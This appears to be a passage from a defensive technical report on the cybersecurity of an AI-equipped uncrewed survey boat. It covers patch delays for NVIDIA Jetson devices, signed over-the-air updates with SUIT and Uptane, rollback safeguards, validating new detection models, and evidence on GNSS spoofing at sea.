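
Suppose the survey boat's integrator needs 60 days to build and test an update, approval takes 30 days, and the boat takes another 45 to reach port and a technician. The patch gap is 60 + 30 + 45 = 135 days.

If four relevant advisories appear each year and each stays open for 135 days, together they add up to 4 × 135 = 540 advisory-days of exposure a year. Dividing by 365 gives the average number open at any moment:

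4 × 135 / 365 ≈ 1.5

The figure of four is realistic, since NVIDIA issued Jetson bulletins on 11 February, 25 February, 15 July and 14 October 2025. If all four had applied to the boat and the technician had installed each fix 135 days after its bulletin, the February fixes would have been installed on 26 June and 10 July. The next bulletin came five days later, and its fix would still not have been installed when the October bulletin appeared. Between 11 February 2025 and 26 February 2026, when the technician would have installed the October fix, the boat would have been free of known, unpatched Jetson flaws for only those five days in July.

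The 45-day wait is pessimistic, because it slightly exceeds a full six-week voyage. With the average wait of 21 days, the gap falls to 111 days and the average number of open advisories to 1.2. Also replacing the 60 days of integration with OE4T's 26 would reduce the gap to 77 days and the average number of open advisories to 0.8, but only if the integrator could build and test its own image instantly. With the October 2025 update, by contrast, an integrator that had to wait about 120 days for a version with the memory problem corrected would have had a gap of about 195 days, even if its own tests had taken no time.

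These averages count advisories, and one advisory may cover several flaws. They also exclude the boat's satellite terminal, autopilot and firewall, which have their own fixes and delays.

### Old charts and open commands

Outdated software is a problem on crewed ships too. MarineLink's *Navigating the "Third Era" of Maritime Cyber Risk* (2026) says that electronic chart displays often run Windows 7 or even Windows XP, which no longer receive security patches, and that crews frequently update the charts with USB drives they have also connected to office computers. The article, by security consultant Scott Blough, gives no sample, so it cannot show what share of ships this describes. The use of old operating systems is plausible, since replacing the one on a certified chart display can mean replacing the display.

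JetPack 4 is the clearest sign of the same problem in AI devices. Ubuntu's *JetPack 4 EOL* describes it as "widely deployed", without giving a count of devices, and says its security updates ended in November 2024. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, sells extended support for such systems, so it has a reason to stress the danger. The calculation above no longer works for any devices that remain in service without extra support, because new flaws are never patched and the total number of open flaws can only rise.

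Drones also have a weakness that an update may not remove. Many small drones and uncrewed boats receive commands through MAVLink, a compact protocol for messages such as a new waypoint or an order to land. The first version has no authentication, so an autopilot cannot distinguish its operator's commands from correctly formatted ones sent by a stranger. The second version can add a signature to each message, calculated from a secret key and a timestamp. But signing is optional, and the operator has to set it up. Signing also does not encrypt the message, so an eavesdropper can still read it.

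A drone can therefore have every available patch and still accept commands from an attacker. The attacker must be able to send messages to the autopilot, and an encrypted radio link can prevent that from outside. Encryption does not help if the attacker already controls the Jetson, which has a legitimate connection to the autopilot. The protocol's design does not show how many drones fly without signing.

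### Does AI leave defenders less time?

Security Today's *AI Vulnerabilities Pose Growing Risk to Maritime Sector* reports that the average time from a flaw's publication to an exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to five days in 2024. It says attackers now turn most flaws into working attacks in under 48 hours, and AI-driven tools can target systems within 15 minutes. The article draws on a report by the security vendor Cydome.

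The downward trend is believable, because a published fix shows where the old code was wrong and an AI system that reads code quickly can shorten the work of turning that clue into an attack. But the article gives no sample or method for the figures, and it is unclear whether they cover all flaws or only those that attackers eventually exploited. Counting only exploited flaws would make the average look much more alarming. Most of the fall from 63 days to five came before 2026, so it is weak evidence about the effect of this year's AI tools.

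Even if the figures are right, they matter less to the survey boat than to an office that patches within a week. With a gap of 135 days, an exploit that arrives on day 63 leaves the boat exposed for 72 days, one that arrives on day five for 130 days, and one that arrives on day two for 133 days. The fall from 63 days to five nearly doubled the boat's exposure, but the fall from five to two adds only three days. The owner would gain far more by shortening integration than by worrying about whether attackers need two days or five.

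AI could do more harm by increasing the number of flaws found. Eight relevant advisories a year would double the average number open at any time to about three and give the integrator twice as many updates to test. This would happen even if only well-meaning researchers used the tools, because every flaw they report needs a fix that must pass through the same chain.

Public counts do not yet show whether this is happening to Jetson. The stack.watch list has 11 Jetson flaws for 2021 and two for 2025, but it is too incomplete to reveal a trend because it omits at least two flaws from the July 2025 bulletin that the UAE council lists.

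Two flaws in NVIDIA's bulletin of 31 March 2026 inspired ONEKEY's researchers to look for related ones, and they found their own on 13 May, 43 days later. Kaiser describes an audit and does not credit AI with the discovery. A boat on a 135-day schedule would still have been waiting for the March fix when the researchers found a way around part of it.

### Flaws that an attacker cannot reach

The best argument against alarm is that attackers can't exploit many of these flaws over the internet. Of the two October 2025 flaws, one requires a program already running on the device and the other requires administrator rights. ONEKEY's flaw and the two that inspired it require physical access. A survey boat would have no use for many of the kernel parts in Ubuntu's September notice, such as file systems for server clusters.

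Halo Security's *NVIDIA Jetson Initialization Logic Vulnerability Allows Data Tampering and Disclosure* makes the same argument about CVE-2026-24148. It says that Jetsons are not meant to face the public internet and that an attacker would need local access or a position within the device's environment. This seems to conflict with NVIDIA and NIST, which both rate the flaw as exploitable over a network. Most likely, an attacker can exploit it over a network but first needs access to the one the device is on.

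If only one of the four yearly advisories concerns a flaw that outsiders can reach, the average falls to 1 × 135 / 365, or about 0.4. The boat would then have such a flaw open for 135 days a year instead of nearly all the time. An owner could reasonably bring the boat back early for that fix and leave the other three for the scheduled port call.

That works only while the attacker stays outside. The hackers in NPR's account of the tankers reportedly entered through the office network and then moved to OT, where an intruder can use flaws that need local access. A camera or radio receiver can also bring malicious data to the device without any internet connection, so a flaw in a video decoder may be easier to reach than it appears on a network diagram. When the Iranian warship took two Saildrones out of the Red Sea for the night, its crew had the physical access that some flaws require.

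## How can software be updated safely on a platform nobody can reach?

An update puts new code on the survey boat's computer remotely, which is also what an intruder wants to do. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things*, a 2022 document from the internet standards body IETF, calls a firmware update remote code execution "by definition". A safe update system has to reject unauthorized code and keep working when the owner makes a mistake.

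| Failure | Effect on the survey boat | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A technician installs an unsigned file from a USB stick | The Jetson runs whatever the file contains | A signed description of each update |
| A thief copies the signing key | The Jetson accepts the thief's software as genuine | Several keys, stored offline |
| An intruder takes over the management server | The intruder can reach every boat at once | Separate keys for publishing software and for assigning it to boats |
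| An attacker resends an old but genuine release | A flaw that the owner had fixed comes back | Version counters and expiry dates |
| Power fails halfway through | The Jetson may not start again | Two copies of the system |
| The new release has a fault | The boat loses its camera or its link to shore | A trial period, and release to a few boats first |

### KA-SAT

In 2022 an intruder used a management network to disable tens of thousands of satellite modems. The modems used KA-SAT, a satellite that provides broadband in Europe. The US company Viasat owned the satellite, and a subsidiary of the French operator Eutelsat ran the ground network. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attacker got in on 24 February through a misconfigured VPN appliance and moved to the part of the network that controlled the modems. The attacker then sent a large number of home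 modems commands at the same time that overwrote key data in their flash memory (their permanent storage), and the modems could no longer connect. The UK, the EU and the United States attributed the operation to Russia, according to BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency*.

Viasat describes the attacker's commands as legitimate and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its firmware or misused the normal update process. Checking signatures on updates would therefore not have stopped the attack. A boat owner who signs every update but lets the management server erase a boat's storage on request has the same weakness.

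It is less clear what ran on the modems. Security researcher Ruben Santamarta compared the memory of an attacked modem with that of an untouched one and found heavy corruption. Hackaday's *The Great Euro Sat Hack Should Be A Warning To Us All* (2022) reports that some modems' status lights did not turn on. In Reversemode's *Viasat incident* (2022), Santamarta notes that AcidRain, a data-wiping program, can produce the same pattern of damage, and asks whether malicious code had run on the modems. BTW Media says Viasat later confirmed that the wiper was consistent with the attack. The description of Viasat's DEF CON talk, *Defending KA-SAT*, also mentions a malicious toolkit. The attacker most likely used legitimate commands to deliver and start the wiper. If so, modems that refused to run unsigned programs might have survived.

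Some modems recovered after an over-the-air update. Viasat sent replacements for the rest, nearly 30,000 by 30 March, 34 days after the attack. The electronics were undamaged and a factory reset could restore a modem, but Viasat considered replacement more efficient. Unlike a household, the survey boat would have to come home for a new modem, as the ships in the Fanava attack presumably did. The Viasat attack was not an attack on ships, since it did not affect KA-SAT's government customers or the mobility customers that Viasat managed directly.

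### What a signed manifest stops

A manifest is a small file that describes an update. It lists the devices the update is for, the location of the software and its sequence number. It also contains a digest, a short value that is computed from the software and changes if anybody alters it. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key. Because the digest is inside the manifest, one signature protects both the manifest and the software.

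The IETF's SUIT group (Software Updates for Internet of Things) is standardising such a format. Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates*, give five steps for installing an update:

1. Verify the manifest's signature.
2. Check that the update is meant for this device.
3. Fetch the software.
4. Install it.
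5. Verify the installed copy against the digest.

The signature check comes first because the program that reads manifests may have flaws that a file from an untrusted source could exploit. The second step matters to an owner with both Xavier and Orin boats, because the same integrator may sign images for both, and a correctly signed image for one could disable the other.

Signing at the source also means the download server does not have to be trustworthy. Someone who breaks into it can withhold updates but cannot change them. Signing also protects updates carried on a USB stick, and the SUIT format lets a publisher bundle the manifest and software into a single file for removable storage. If an infected laptop altered that file, the Jetson would reject it. The signature would not protect against a stick that attacks the USB driver before the Jetson reads the manifest.

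Checking signatures also doesn't help if the attacker can sign updates. Many companies keep their signing key in a hardware security module, which produces signatures without revealing the key. An IETF document points out that if an internet-connected server can request signatures from the module, an intruder on the server can request them too. An intruder on a developer's computer may not need to request signatures, because malware there can alter the software before anyone signs it. For large fleets and critical devices, the document recommends preparing manifests in a protected environment, such as a computer with no network connection.

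SUIT is unfinished. IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* lists the June 2026 draft of the manifest format as waiting for publication because of a missing reference. The group has published final versions of only its architecture and threat model. A buyer whose supplier advertises SUIT support should ask which draft the product follows.

### Splitting the keys

With a single signing key, one theft is enough to take over a fleet. The Update Framework, or TUF, divides the authority among several roles with separate keys. A root file lists the trusted keys, how many of them must sign for each role, and when the file itself expires, according to an early copy of the TUF client specification. Uptane adapts the scheme to road vehicles, and its standard names autonomous aerial vehicles as another possible use. Both have four main roles:

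- Root says which keys the device should trust and can revoke them.
- Targets lists the software files with their sizes and digests.
- Snapshot records which lists belong together, so an attacker cannot combine parts of different releases.
- Timestamp shows whether anything new is available.

Uptane also uses two servers. According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), earlier systems could not both tailor updates to each vehicle on demand and withstand a break-in, because the first requires keys on a running server and the second requires keys stored elsewhere. In Uptane, people use offline keys to sign the software in an image repository. An automated director repository chooses what each vehicle should install and signs its choice with online keys. The vehicle's main computer accepts a file only if both repositories have signed for it.

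An intruder who takes over the director for the survey boat's fleet can hold back updates or choose genuine releases that work badly together. Counters and hardware identifiers in the image repository's signed lists prevent the boats from installing an obsolete release or one for the wrong module. To install malicious software, the intruder would also need the offline keys. Uptane's deployment guide suggests requiring signatures from at least five of eight administrators for root files and three of four keys for the main software list, so one stolen key would not be enough.

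These measures would have helped the KA-SAT modems only if management commands had gone through similar checks. The survey boat's owner could require an offline signature for any command that erases storage or replaces keys. Such commands would then be slow to issue, but they are rarely urgent.

If someone steals the keys, Uptane recommends revoking them and updating the affected vehicles by hand, typically at a dealership. Without trusted hardware, it is hard to be sure that a remote update has regained control of a compromised computer. The survey boat would have to be updated at its home port, which can be up to six weeks away.

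### What time is it on the boat?

Expiry dates help devices that have been out of contact reject outdated updates. Suppose a boat is running release 5, the current release is 8, and release 7 fixed a serious flaw. An attacker offers the boat release 6, which still has the flaw. Its signature is genuine and its number is higher than 5, so a version counter alone would let it through. If the manifest for release 6 has expired, the boat can reject it.

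The boat needs the correct date to tell whether update files have expired. It can get precise time from its GNSS receiver, but the Uptane guide advises against using GPS as a secure time source because spoofing is common. An attacker could set the date back so that expired files look current, or set it forward so that every valid update looks expired, which would block patches without interfering with the satellite link. The guide instead recommends cryptographically protected network time, which the boat could get over that link.

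The guide suggests that the files showing whether an update is available should expire after about a day, and root files after about a year. A boat that has been out of contact for a week then needs a fresh set before it installs anything, including an update from a USB stick. The files are small, so this is no great burden. For a discontinued device, however, IETF says that the last valid release should have no expiry date. Otherwise the owner of an old Xavier module might one day be unable to reinstall the only software it has.

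### Two copies of the system

Moran and colleagues require a device to remain usable if power or the network fails during an update. One common design divides the storage into two partitions, A and B, each big enough for a complete system. If the boat is running release 7 from partition A, an update to release 8 goes as follows:

1. The Jetson writes release 8 to partition B. If the power fails, release 7 is still intact.
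2. It checks the digest of the new copy and marks B for one trial start.
3. It restarts from B while a hardware timer, called a watchdog, counts down.
4. If release 8 passes its tests, the Jetson makes B the normal choice. If the tests fail or the timer runs out, the Jetson restarts from A.

The result depends heavily on the tests. NVIDIA's October 2025 update had camera and memory faults, but it would have passed a test that only checked whether Linux had started. The survey boat should also check that the camera is delivering frames, the model loads and runs at its usual speed, the autopilot responds and the pilot on shore can connect. The connection matters most, because nobody can repair the boat remotely without it. The pilot also needs to choose a quiet stretch of water for the update, since the boat has no AI lookout while the Jetson restarts.

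Two partitions do not protect against an intruder with full control of the Jetson, who can overwrite both. A small recovery system in storage that the running software cannot write to would help. The design also does not cover the autopilot or the satellite terminal, which need their own fallback copies.

### The way back is also a way in

An anti-rollback counter keeps attackers from reinstalling an old release, but it can also stop the owner from going back to the last release that worked. The draft by Moran and colleagues requires a device to reject any manifest with a sequence number lower than its current one, but allows it to select the next most recent manifest if the latest fails. Whether a device can follow both rules depends on when a new number becomes the current one.

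If the Jetson raises its counter to 8 as soon as it installs release 8, and release 8 then fails to start, the boat has no software it can run. Release 7 is still intact in partition A, but the counter prevents it from running.

The usual solution is to raise the counter only after the new release passes its trial. During the trial the counter stays at 7, so the Jetson can return to release 7. Once release 8 passes, the counter moves to 8 and the old copy in partition A can no longer start. The Jetson should then copy release 8 into A, or the boat will have only one system it can start. This copying uses no satellite data.

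During the trial, an attacker who can cut the power or jam the satellite link may be able to make release 8 fail its tests, which would return the boat to the flawed release 7. That is better than losing the boat, and repeated failures should make the pilot suspicious. A longer trial reveals more faults but gives an attacker more time to force a return to release 7. Two days seems reasonable for a boat with a patch gap of 135 days.

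Some faults will appear only later, such as when the Jetson overheats on the first hot day. Uptane's preferred policy is to raise the counter only when a release fixes a flaw that must not return, so other releases can be undone. If the owner has to undo a security release, the publisher can use the offline keys to sign the older software again with a higher counter value, but this also restores the old flaw. It is better, though slower, to publish a release 9 that combines the stable parts of release 7 with the security fix.

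A strict counter that had already advanced would have kept owners from following NVIDIA's advice to undo the October 2025 update.

### 6.7 hours or 20 minutes

Suppose the survey boat's satellite link carries 2 megabits per second and a full system image is 6 gigabytes. There are eight bits in a byte, so the image is 48,000 megabits:

48,000 / 2 = 24,000 seconds ≈ 6.7 hours

A difference file contains only what has changed since an earlier release. A 300-megabyte difference file takes 20 minutes to send at 2 megabits per second.

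Both figures assume that the update has the whole link to itself. If the pilot's video and the survey data leave only a quarter of the link free, the full image takes nearly 27 hours and the difference file 80 minutes. Either download can finish during a six-week voyage, provided the Jetson can resume it after an interruption. An attacker could also slow the download, so Uptane requires devices to monitor its speed. On a boat, though, it would be hard to tell an attack from a poor satellite connection.

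A difference file works only with the exact release the publisher made it for. The SUIT threat model therefore requires the manifest to include a digest of that release. With two partitions, the Jetson can read the old system from A and build the new one in B, so a failed attempt loses time but leaves the old system intact. If boats have missed different updates, the publisher needs a difference file for each starting release and must keep the old images to make them.

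Installing updates at sea would remove most of the 45-day wait for a port call. The patch gap would fall from 135 days to a little over 90, and the average number of open advisories from 1.5 to about 1. The remaining 90 days are spent on the integrator's tests and the approval process, which a faster link would not shorten.

### One boat before the fleet

The Uptane guide recommends trying an update on reserved vehicles before sending it to the rest. A boat owner would start with boats in port, where a technician can open the hatch, then update one or two near the coast, and leave those on long voyages until last. *Update Management Extensions for Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) Manifests* (Moran and Takayama, 2026) proposes additions to SUIT that give operators more precise control over how updates are distributed and installed.

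Staging finds common faults much more reliably than rare ones. If a fault affects a share p of boats at random, the chance that it appears on at least one of k test boats is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With five test boats, a fault that affects 20% of boats has a 67% chance of appearing, but one that affects 5% has only a 23% chance. An owner with a small fleet can improve on random selection by testing one boat of each hardware type, because faults often depend on a particular camera or board.

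Staging updates will not stop an intruder who controls the server that decides which boats update next. In the KA-SAT attack, the intruder reached many modems at once. Each boat could enforce its own waiting period and install an update sooner only with a second signature from the pilot.

The SUIT and Uptane documents specify how devices should behave but do not give success, failure or recovery rates for vessels or drones. Viasat's figures do not yield a recovery rate either, because the company gives no exact number of affected modems and does not say how many recovered over the air. Suppose a fleet of 20 boats installs four updates a year and 1% of installations fail, which is 0.8 failures a year. If the second partition restores 95% of the failed boats, the owner has to recover a boat at sea about once every 25 years. If it restores only half, the owner has to do so about once every two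 and a half years. A buyer should ask the supplier for both the failure and recovery percentages and the number of installations behind them.

### A correctly signed model can be worse

The same channel can deliver new AI models. IETF's *A Firmware Update Architecture for IoT* (2021) describes a design that can carry arbitrary data as well as firmware. A 50-megabyte model would reach the survey boat in 200 seconds, so the owner may be tempted to send new ones often. The signature shows who released the model and that nobody has altered it since, but not how well the model finds boats.

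A new model can have a higher average score than the old one and still miss more vessels in some conditions. Suppose 90% of the test images show daylight and 10% show night. The old model finds 94% of vessels by day and 90% at night, for an average of 93.6%. The new one finds 97% by day but only 75% at night, for an average of 94.8%. With the new model, the boat misses a quarter of vessels at night instead of a tenth. The owner should compare the two models separately for night, glare, rain, small craft and distant craft, and reject the new one if it does worse in any condition where a miss could cause a collision.

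A new model can also be incompatible with the software around it. For example, the program that decides whether to change course may ignore detections below a certain confidence score. If the new model gives lower scores for the same boats, it could detect every boat and still fail to trigger a turn. The model, its settings and the software that runs it should therefore be tested together. SUIT can require a device to update interdependent parts at the same time.

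After tests on recorded voyages, the new model can run on the boat while the old one keeps control of the steering, and the Jetson records where the two disagree. If the Jetson cannot run both fast enough, the new model can process saved images while the boat is in port. The trial has to be long because, even if the new model misses nothing in n independent encounters, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 encounters without a miss, it could still be missing one vessel in a hundred. Someone also has to check the images where the models agree, because both may have overlooked the same vessel.

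Models should have a version counter separate from the operating system's. An older model usually contains no security flaw, so the boat can keep it in storage and switch back quickly if the new one performs badly. The owner should block an old model only for a specific reason, such as a known adversarial patch that reliably fools it.

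## How are position signals falsified, and how often does it happen?

A survey boat with every patch installed and every update signed still computes its position from satellite signals that a nearby transmitter can imitate.

### From travel time to position

Each GNSS satellite broadcasts where it is and when it sent the signal. The receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light, c, to get a distance. Its own clock is imprecise, so every distance is wrong by the same amount:

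measured distance = true distance + c × clock error

The receiver has to solve for four unknowns (its three coordinates and its clock error), so it needs at least four satellites. The timing must be very precise, because an error of a millionth of a second in one signal changes the calculated distance to that satellite by 300 metres.

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are weaker than the receiver's own electronic noise when they arrive. According to Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*, this weakness makes them easy to disrupt. The receiver can find the signals only because it already has their pattern. For civil signals that pattern is public, and most of these signals carry no proof of who sent them.

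Jamming makes the receiver lose its position, which is at least obvious. Spoofing leaves it with a position that may look normal.

A single spoofing transmitter gives every receiver in range the same false position, so dozens of ships can appear at one airport at the same moment. A ship farther from the transmitter receives all the false satellite signals slightly later, by the same amount. The receiver's calculation counts this shared delay as clock error, so the position does not change.

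### Where the false position goes

On the survey boat, a false position reaches the pilot's chart display, the AIS broadcast, the autopilot and the AI tracker at about the same time.

When a boat's GNSS signal is falsified, the pilot on shore sees the boat in the wrong place on the chart. Other ships do too, because AIS takes its position from the GNSS receiver. *AIS Cybersecurity* (Levy, Gudess and Hendler, 2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, describes AIS as an open broadcast of unauthenticated, self-reported data. Large ships under way send a new position every 2 to 10 seconds, so a false position spreads quickly.

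The autopilot is the most dangerous of the four. If false signals move the boat's computed position east at half a metre per second, or about one knot, the autopilot steers west to compensate, as it would for a current. After an hour the boat is 1.8 kilometres west of its planned line, but the pilot's chart shows it exactly on the line. Jahshan Bhatti and Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas demonstrated this in 2013 on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's consent. The false signals showed a gentle drift, and correcting for it took the yacht off course.

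The tracker fails differently because radar measures where a ship is relative to the boat, so the software has to add the boat's own position before it can compare the echo with an AIS report. If that position is 500 metres too far north, the software places every radar echo 500 metres too far north, while the AIS reports of unaffected ships stay where they are. In the matching formula used by Liu and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 50 metres for latitude, the latitude term alone becomes (500/50)² = 100. The software would probably reject the match and show one ship as two. A collision check that uses only radar distances and bearings would still work, because it doesn't need the boat's latitude.

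### Spoofed ships and lying ships

A false AIS position can have three different causes, and only one of them affects the survey boat's own navigation.

| What is false | Source of the false signal | Whose navigation is affected |
|---|---|---|
| The position a receiver computes | An outside transmitter imitating satellites | Every vessel whose receiver accepts the signal |
| The position a ship reports about itself | That ship's own crew or owner | Nobody's directly; other people see the ship in the wrong place |
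| A ship that does not exist | A stranger's AIS transmitter | Nobody's directly; others may steer to avoid an empty patch of sea |

The tanker Hyperion appears to have falsified its own AIS position. The United States, the EU and the UK sanctioned it in 2025 for carrying Russian oil. Its AIS data placed it inland near Vladivostok while it was calling at Russian ports, but data from other ships on the same route showed nothing unusual. Switching AIS off would have been simpler, but insurers and ports treat a missing signal as a warning sign. The false positions are meant to deceive people tracking the ship remotely, since anyone in port can see it.

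### 31 hotspots

The Hyperion case comes from *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026), a Georgia Institute of Technology study that provides the best available evidence of how common spoofing is at sea. Ships broadcast whatever position their receivers compute, so AIS messages also record the receivers' errors. The study used satellite and ground-station data on more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025.

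Their method has four steps:

1. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, predicts each ship's next position on the assumption that it keeps its speed and heading. The filter restarts after any gap of more than seven minutes.
2. The software flags a position that is more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots, or is on land.
3. An episode begins when at least 70% of the positions in a 30-minute window are flagged, and ends after two hours without any.
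4. For each episode, the software draws a line between the last good position before it and the first good position after it. Where lines from different ships cross close together, there may be a common cause.

The limits are deliberately loose. Reflected signals and solar storms can shift a position by hundreds of metres but not by 5 kilometres, and fast patrol boats reach perhaps 45 knots. The fourth step separates regional spoofing from broken equipment and cases like the Hyperion's, which affect one vessel at a time.

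The researchers found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, or about 0.7% of the fleet, with a total of 31,328 hours. Just over half of the ships had only one episode, but 8% had twenty or more. The crossing lines formed 31 hotspots, which the researchers graded by the strength of the evidence:

- 13 are corroborated by outside reports. They include four in the Black Sea, six in East Asia, and one each in the Red Sea, off Gaza and near the Strait of Hormuz.
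- 9 are new, with a distinctive pattern but no outside report. Five are in the North Sea and Baltic, and the others are in the Gulf of Mexico, the Panama Canal, the Canary Islands and the Caspian Sea.
- 9 are only suggestive. Seven of these are on rivers in China and Russia.

Hence the study's claim of strong evidence for at least 22.

The shapes of the false tracks are some of the best evidence. In the Black Sea, ships appeared to sail in near-perfect circles, sometimes for days. Off Gaza, ships' reported positions jumped to the same spot near Queen Alia airport in Jordan, in bursts that coincided with escalations in the war. A broken receiver might make a ship's position jump, but it would not place dozens of unrelated ships at one airport. The ships at each hotspot also came from a median of 30 flag states, which makes it very unlikely that dishonest shipowners coordinated the false positions.

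I would trust the 13 more than the 9.

The new hotspot off Norway has an irregular shape and consists of one short burst, so by the study's criteria it resembles the suggestive group. In the Gulf of Mexico event on 31 December, almost 200 ships jumped at the same time, either due north and south or due east and west. A jump that changes only one coordinate could also come from a data-handling fault, although the researchers found the same pattern in a separate public feed from NOAA.

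The number of ships counted as affected depends heavily on the rule used. In the Gulf event, it is 13 under the 70% rule and 1,196 if a single flagged position is enough. The list of hotspots is less sensitive to such choices. Changing the 5-kilometre limit to anything from 2 to 10 kilometres left all 31 in place, though raising the 70% requirement to 90% left only 17. To check for false alarms, the researchers ran the method on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, and it flagged fewer than 1% of ships in each.

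### What the rules miss

Raymaker and colleagues call their result a lower bound. Their rules exclude shifts of less than 5 kilometres, episodes shorter than 30 minutes, windows in which fewer than 70% of positions are wrong, and attacks on a single ship. The median episode lasted 40 minutes, but that figure is partly a result of the 30-minute minimum.

A slow attack can escape detection however far it eventually moves the ship. The filter bases each prediction on the latest reports, so a drift of half a metre per second never produces a large gap between prediction and report. If the autopilot corrects for the drift, the AIS track looks even more normal, because the boat reports its planned route while it is somewhere else. The attack that most threatens the survey boat could therefore leave an ordinary record. If an attacker made the boat's position jump, but no other ship's, the study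 would class the boat as a faulty or dishonest transmitter.

### 966 million messages from Korea

In *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation*, Park, Cho and Son (2026) looked for smaller events in about 966 million AIS messages from 37,460 vessels in Korean waters in November and December 2024. Their software first removed two kinds of communication fault: ships sharing an identity number, and old messages that the network had resent with new timestamps. It then looked for impossible movements and unusual silences, and kept only those that several ships shared within about 10 kilometres and 30 minutes.

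This filtering left 48 events consistent with spoofing and 98 consistent with jamming. Of about a million suspicious movements that remained after the first step, 86% came from 76 vessels with persistent sensor faults, and only 424, or about one in 2,400, ended up in a spoofing event. Without this kind of filtering, a count of strange AIS positions will mostly include errors from broken equipment.

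The jamming example is fairly convincing. On 26 December, messages from five ships southwest of Jeju Island stopped at the same time for 16 minutes, while messages from 356 others in the wider area kept arriving. The spoofing example is weaker. The reported positions of two ships repeatedly jumped by about 200 metres over five and a half hours, but a third ship within the same two-kilometre radius showed a normal track. A regional transmitter should have affected it too, unless its receiver was better or something blocked the signal.

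South Korea's military had announced GPS jamming in the West Sea that November, so there was real interference in the period. But Park and colleagues could not match any single event to a confirmed incident, so they could not calculate how often their method is wrong. Raymaker and colleagues have the same problem. They list no hotspot inside the Korean study area, even though the two study periods overlap. The findings are compatible, because a 200-metre jump is far below Raymaker and colleagues' distance limit and they did not set out to count jamming.

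### The MSC Antonia

The container ship MSC Antonia was sailing from Sudan when it ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off Jeddah, on 10 May 2025. It stayed there for more than five weeks. The day before the grounding, ships in the Red Sea had reported GPS interference lasting several hours, according to gCaptain.

There is good evidence that false signals reached the ship. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that the ship's AIS track made large jumps and at one point placed it about 80 kilometres inland. Raymaker and colleagues found that other ships had shown the same straight false track four months earlier, in January. The latitudes matched to the fifth decimal place, or within about a metre, which strongly suggests the same source.

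It is less clear whether the false signals caused the grounding. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* attributes the spoofing explanation to companies that analyse ship-tracking data, including Windward and Pole Star Global, and notes that the ship's operator, MSC, had not confirmed it. The source of the signals was also unconfirmed. AIS data show the position the receiver computed, but not what the officers were looking at or whether they still trusted the screen. Down To Earth says that the jump disoriented the crew, but cites no investigation. Spoofing is the most likely explanation, but a fuller account would need data from the ship's voyage recorder and the crew's testimony.

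Some coverage calls the event jamming. In Ship Management International's *Pole Star Global comments on MSC vessel grounding after reported GPS jamming*, a Pole Star executive uses "jamming" to describe an attack with fake signals, which is spoofing.

### Hormuz in 2026

Interference around the Strait of Hormuz rose sharply after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 1 March, Windward counted more than 1,100 ships affected by jamming or spoofing within 24 hours, according to the Czech report *Lodě v Perském zálivu krouží nad letišti a jadernými elektrárnami* from Centrum.cz. Ships appeared at an airport and at the Barakah nuclear power plant, and one large tanker appeared in six areas in a day. The tanker's crew could see where they were by looking out of the window, but the false AIS positions of the ships around them were a harder problem.

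The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills* (2026) reports that expert witness Lee Willcox-Jones told a UK parliamentary hearing that 970 ships a day were jammed in the strait in June. On 24 September, JMIC (2026), a maritime information centre that issues security advisories for the region, still described GNSS interference in the Gulf as recurring.

The figure of 970 presumably includes ships at anchor and elsewhere in the Gulf, because it is too high to count only ships passing through the strait. About 114 cargo ships a day used the strait in June 2025, before the war, and JMIC put the daily average at roughly 30 in late September 2026. The 970 figure also covers only jamming, whereas Windward's covers both jamming and spoofing, so comparing them doesn't show whether things improved between March and June.

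Officials and experts have traced the interference towards the Iranian coast near Bandar Abbas. Humphreys has said he is fairly sure who is responsible, but Iran has not admitted responsibility. The problem predates the war. JMIC reported persistent interference around Bandar Abbas in June 2025, and the Georgia Tech study found its hotspot in data from the previous winter. Raymaker and colleagues present that hotspot as evidence that monitoring can give early warning. However, they place its centre near Abu Dhabi, some 270 kilometres from the Strait of Hormuz, so it is better evidence of interference in the southern Gulf than that monitoring could have predicted interference in the strait.

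Interference also happens far from any war. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes seven ships that made radio calls as they approached Long Beach on the night of 29 January.

### Drones

Drones may be the intended target of much of the spoofing that affects ships. Raymaker and colleagues think the false positions at the Jordanian airport are probably a side effect of defences against drones and aircraft. Many consumer drones are programmed not to fly near airports, which would explain why the false positions are at one.

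The clearest demonstration on a drone was an experiment at White Sands, New Mexico, in June 2012. Humphreys's team sent a small helicopter drone false GPS signals that made its computed height rise. The autopilot responded by descending, and a safety pilot had to take over to keep the drone from hitting the ground. A drone given a false height may have only seconds before it crashes, whereas a boat can stop while someone works out what is wrong.

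The best-known wartime claim of spoofing concerns an American RQ-170 surveillance drone that Iran captured and displayed in December 2011. An Iranian engineer said that his side had spoofed the drone's GPS to make it land, while US officials blamed a malfunction. The public evidence does not show which account is correct.

### Defences in the signal

Galileo, the European satellite system, offers a free authentication service called OSNMA, which the EU declared operational in July 2025. Each satellite adds a short code to its navigation data and releases the key for checking it about 30 seconds later. An attacker who waits for the key is too late to forge the message, if the receiver's clock is roughly right. The survey boat could check its clock against protected network time, which it also needs for software updates.

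OSNMA does not authenticate a signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to compute its position. An attacker can record genuine signals and immediately rebroadcast them with their authentication codes, and the receiver will compute the position of the attacker's antenna. Jamming Galileo may also make a receiver fall back to unauthenticated GPS, unless its owner has configured it to raise an alarm instead.

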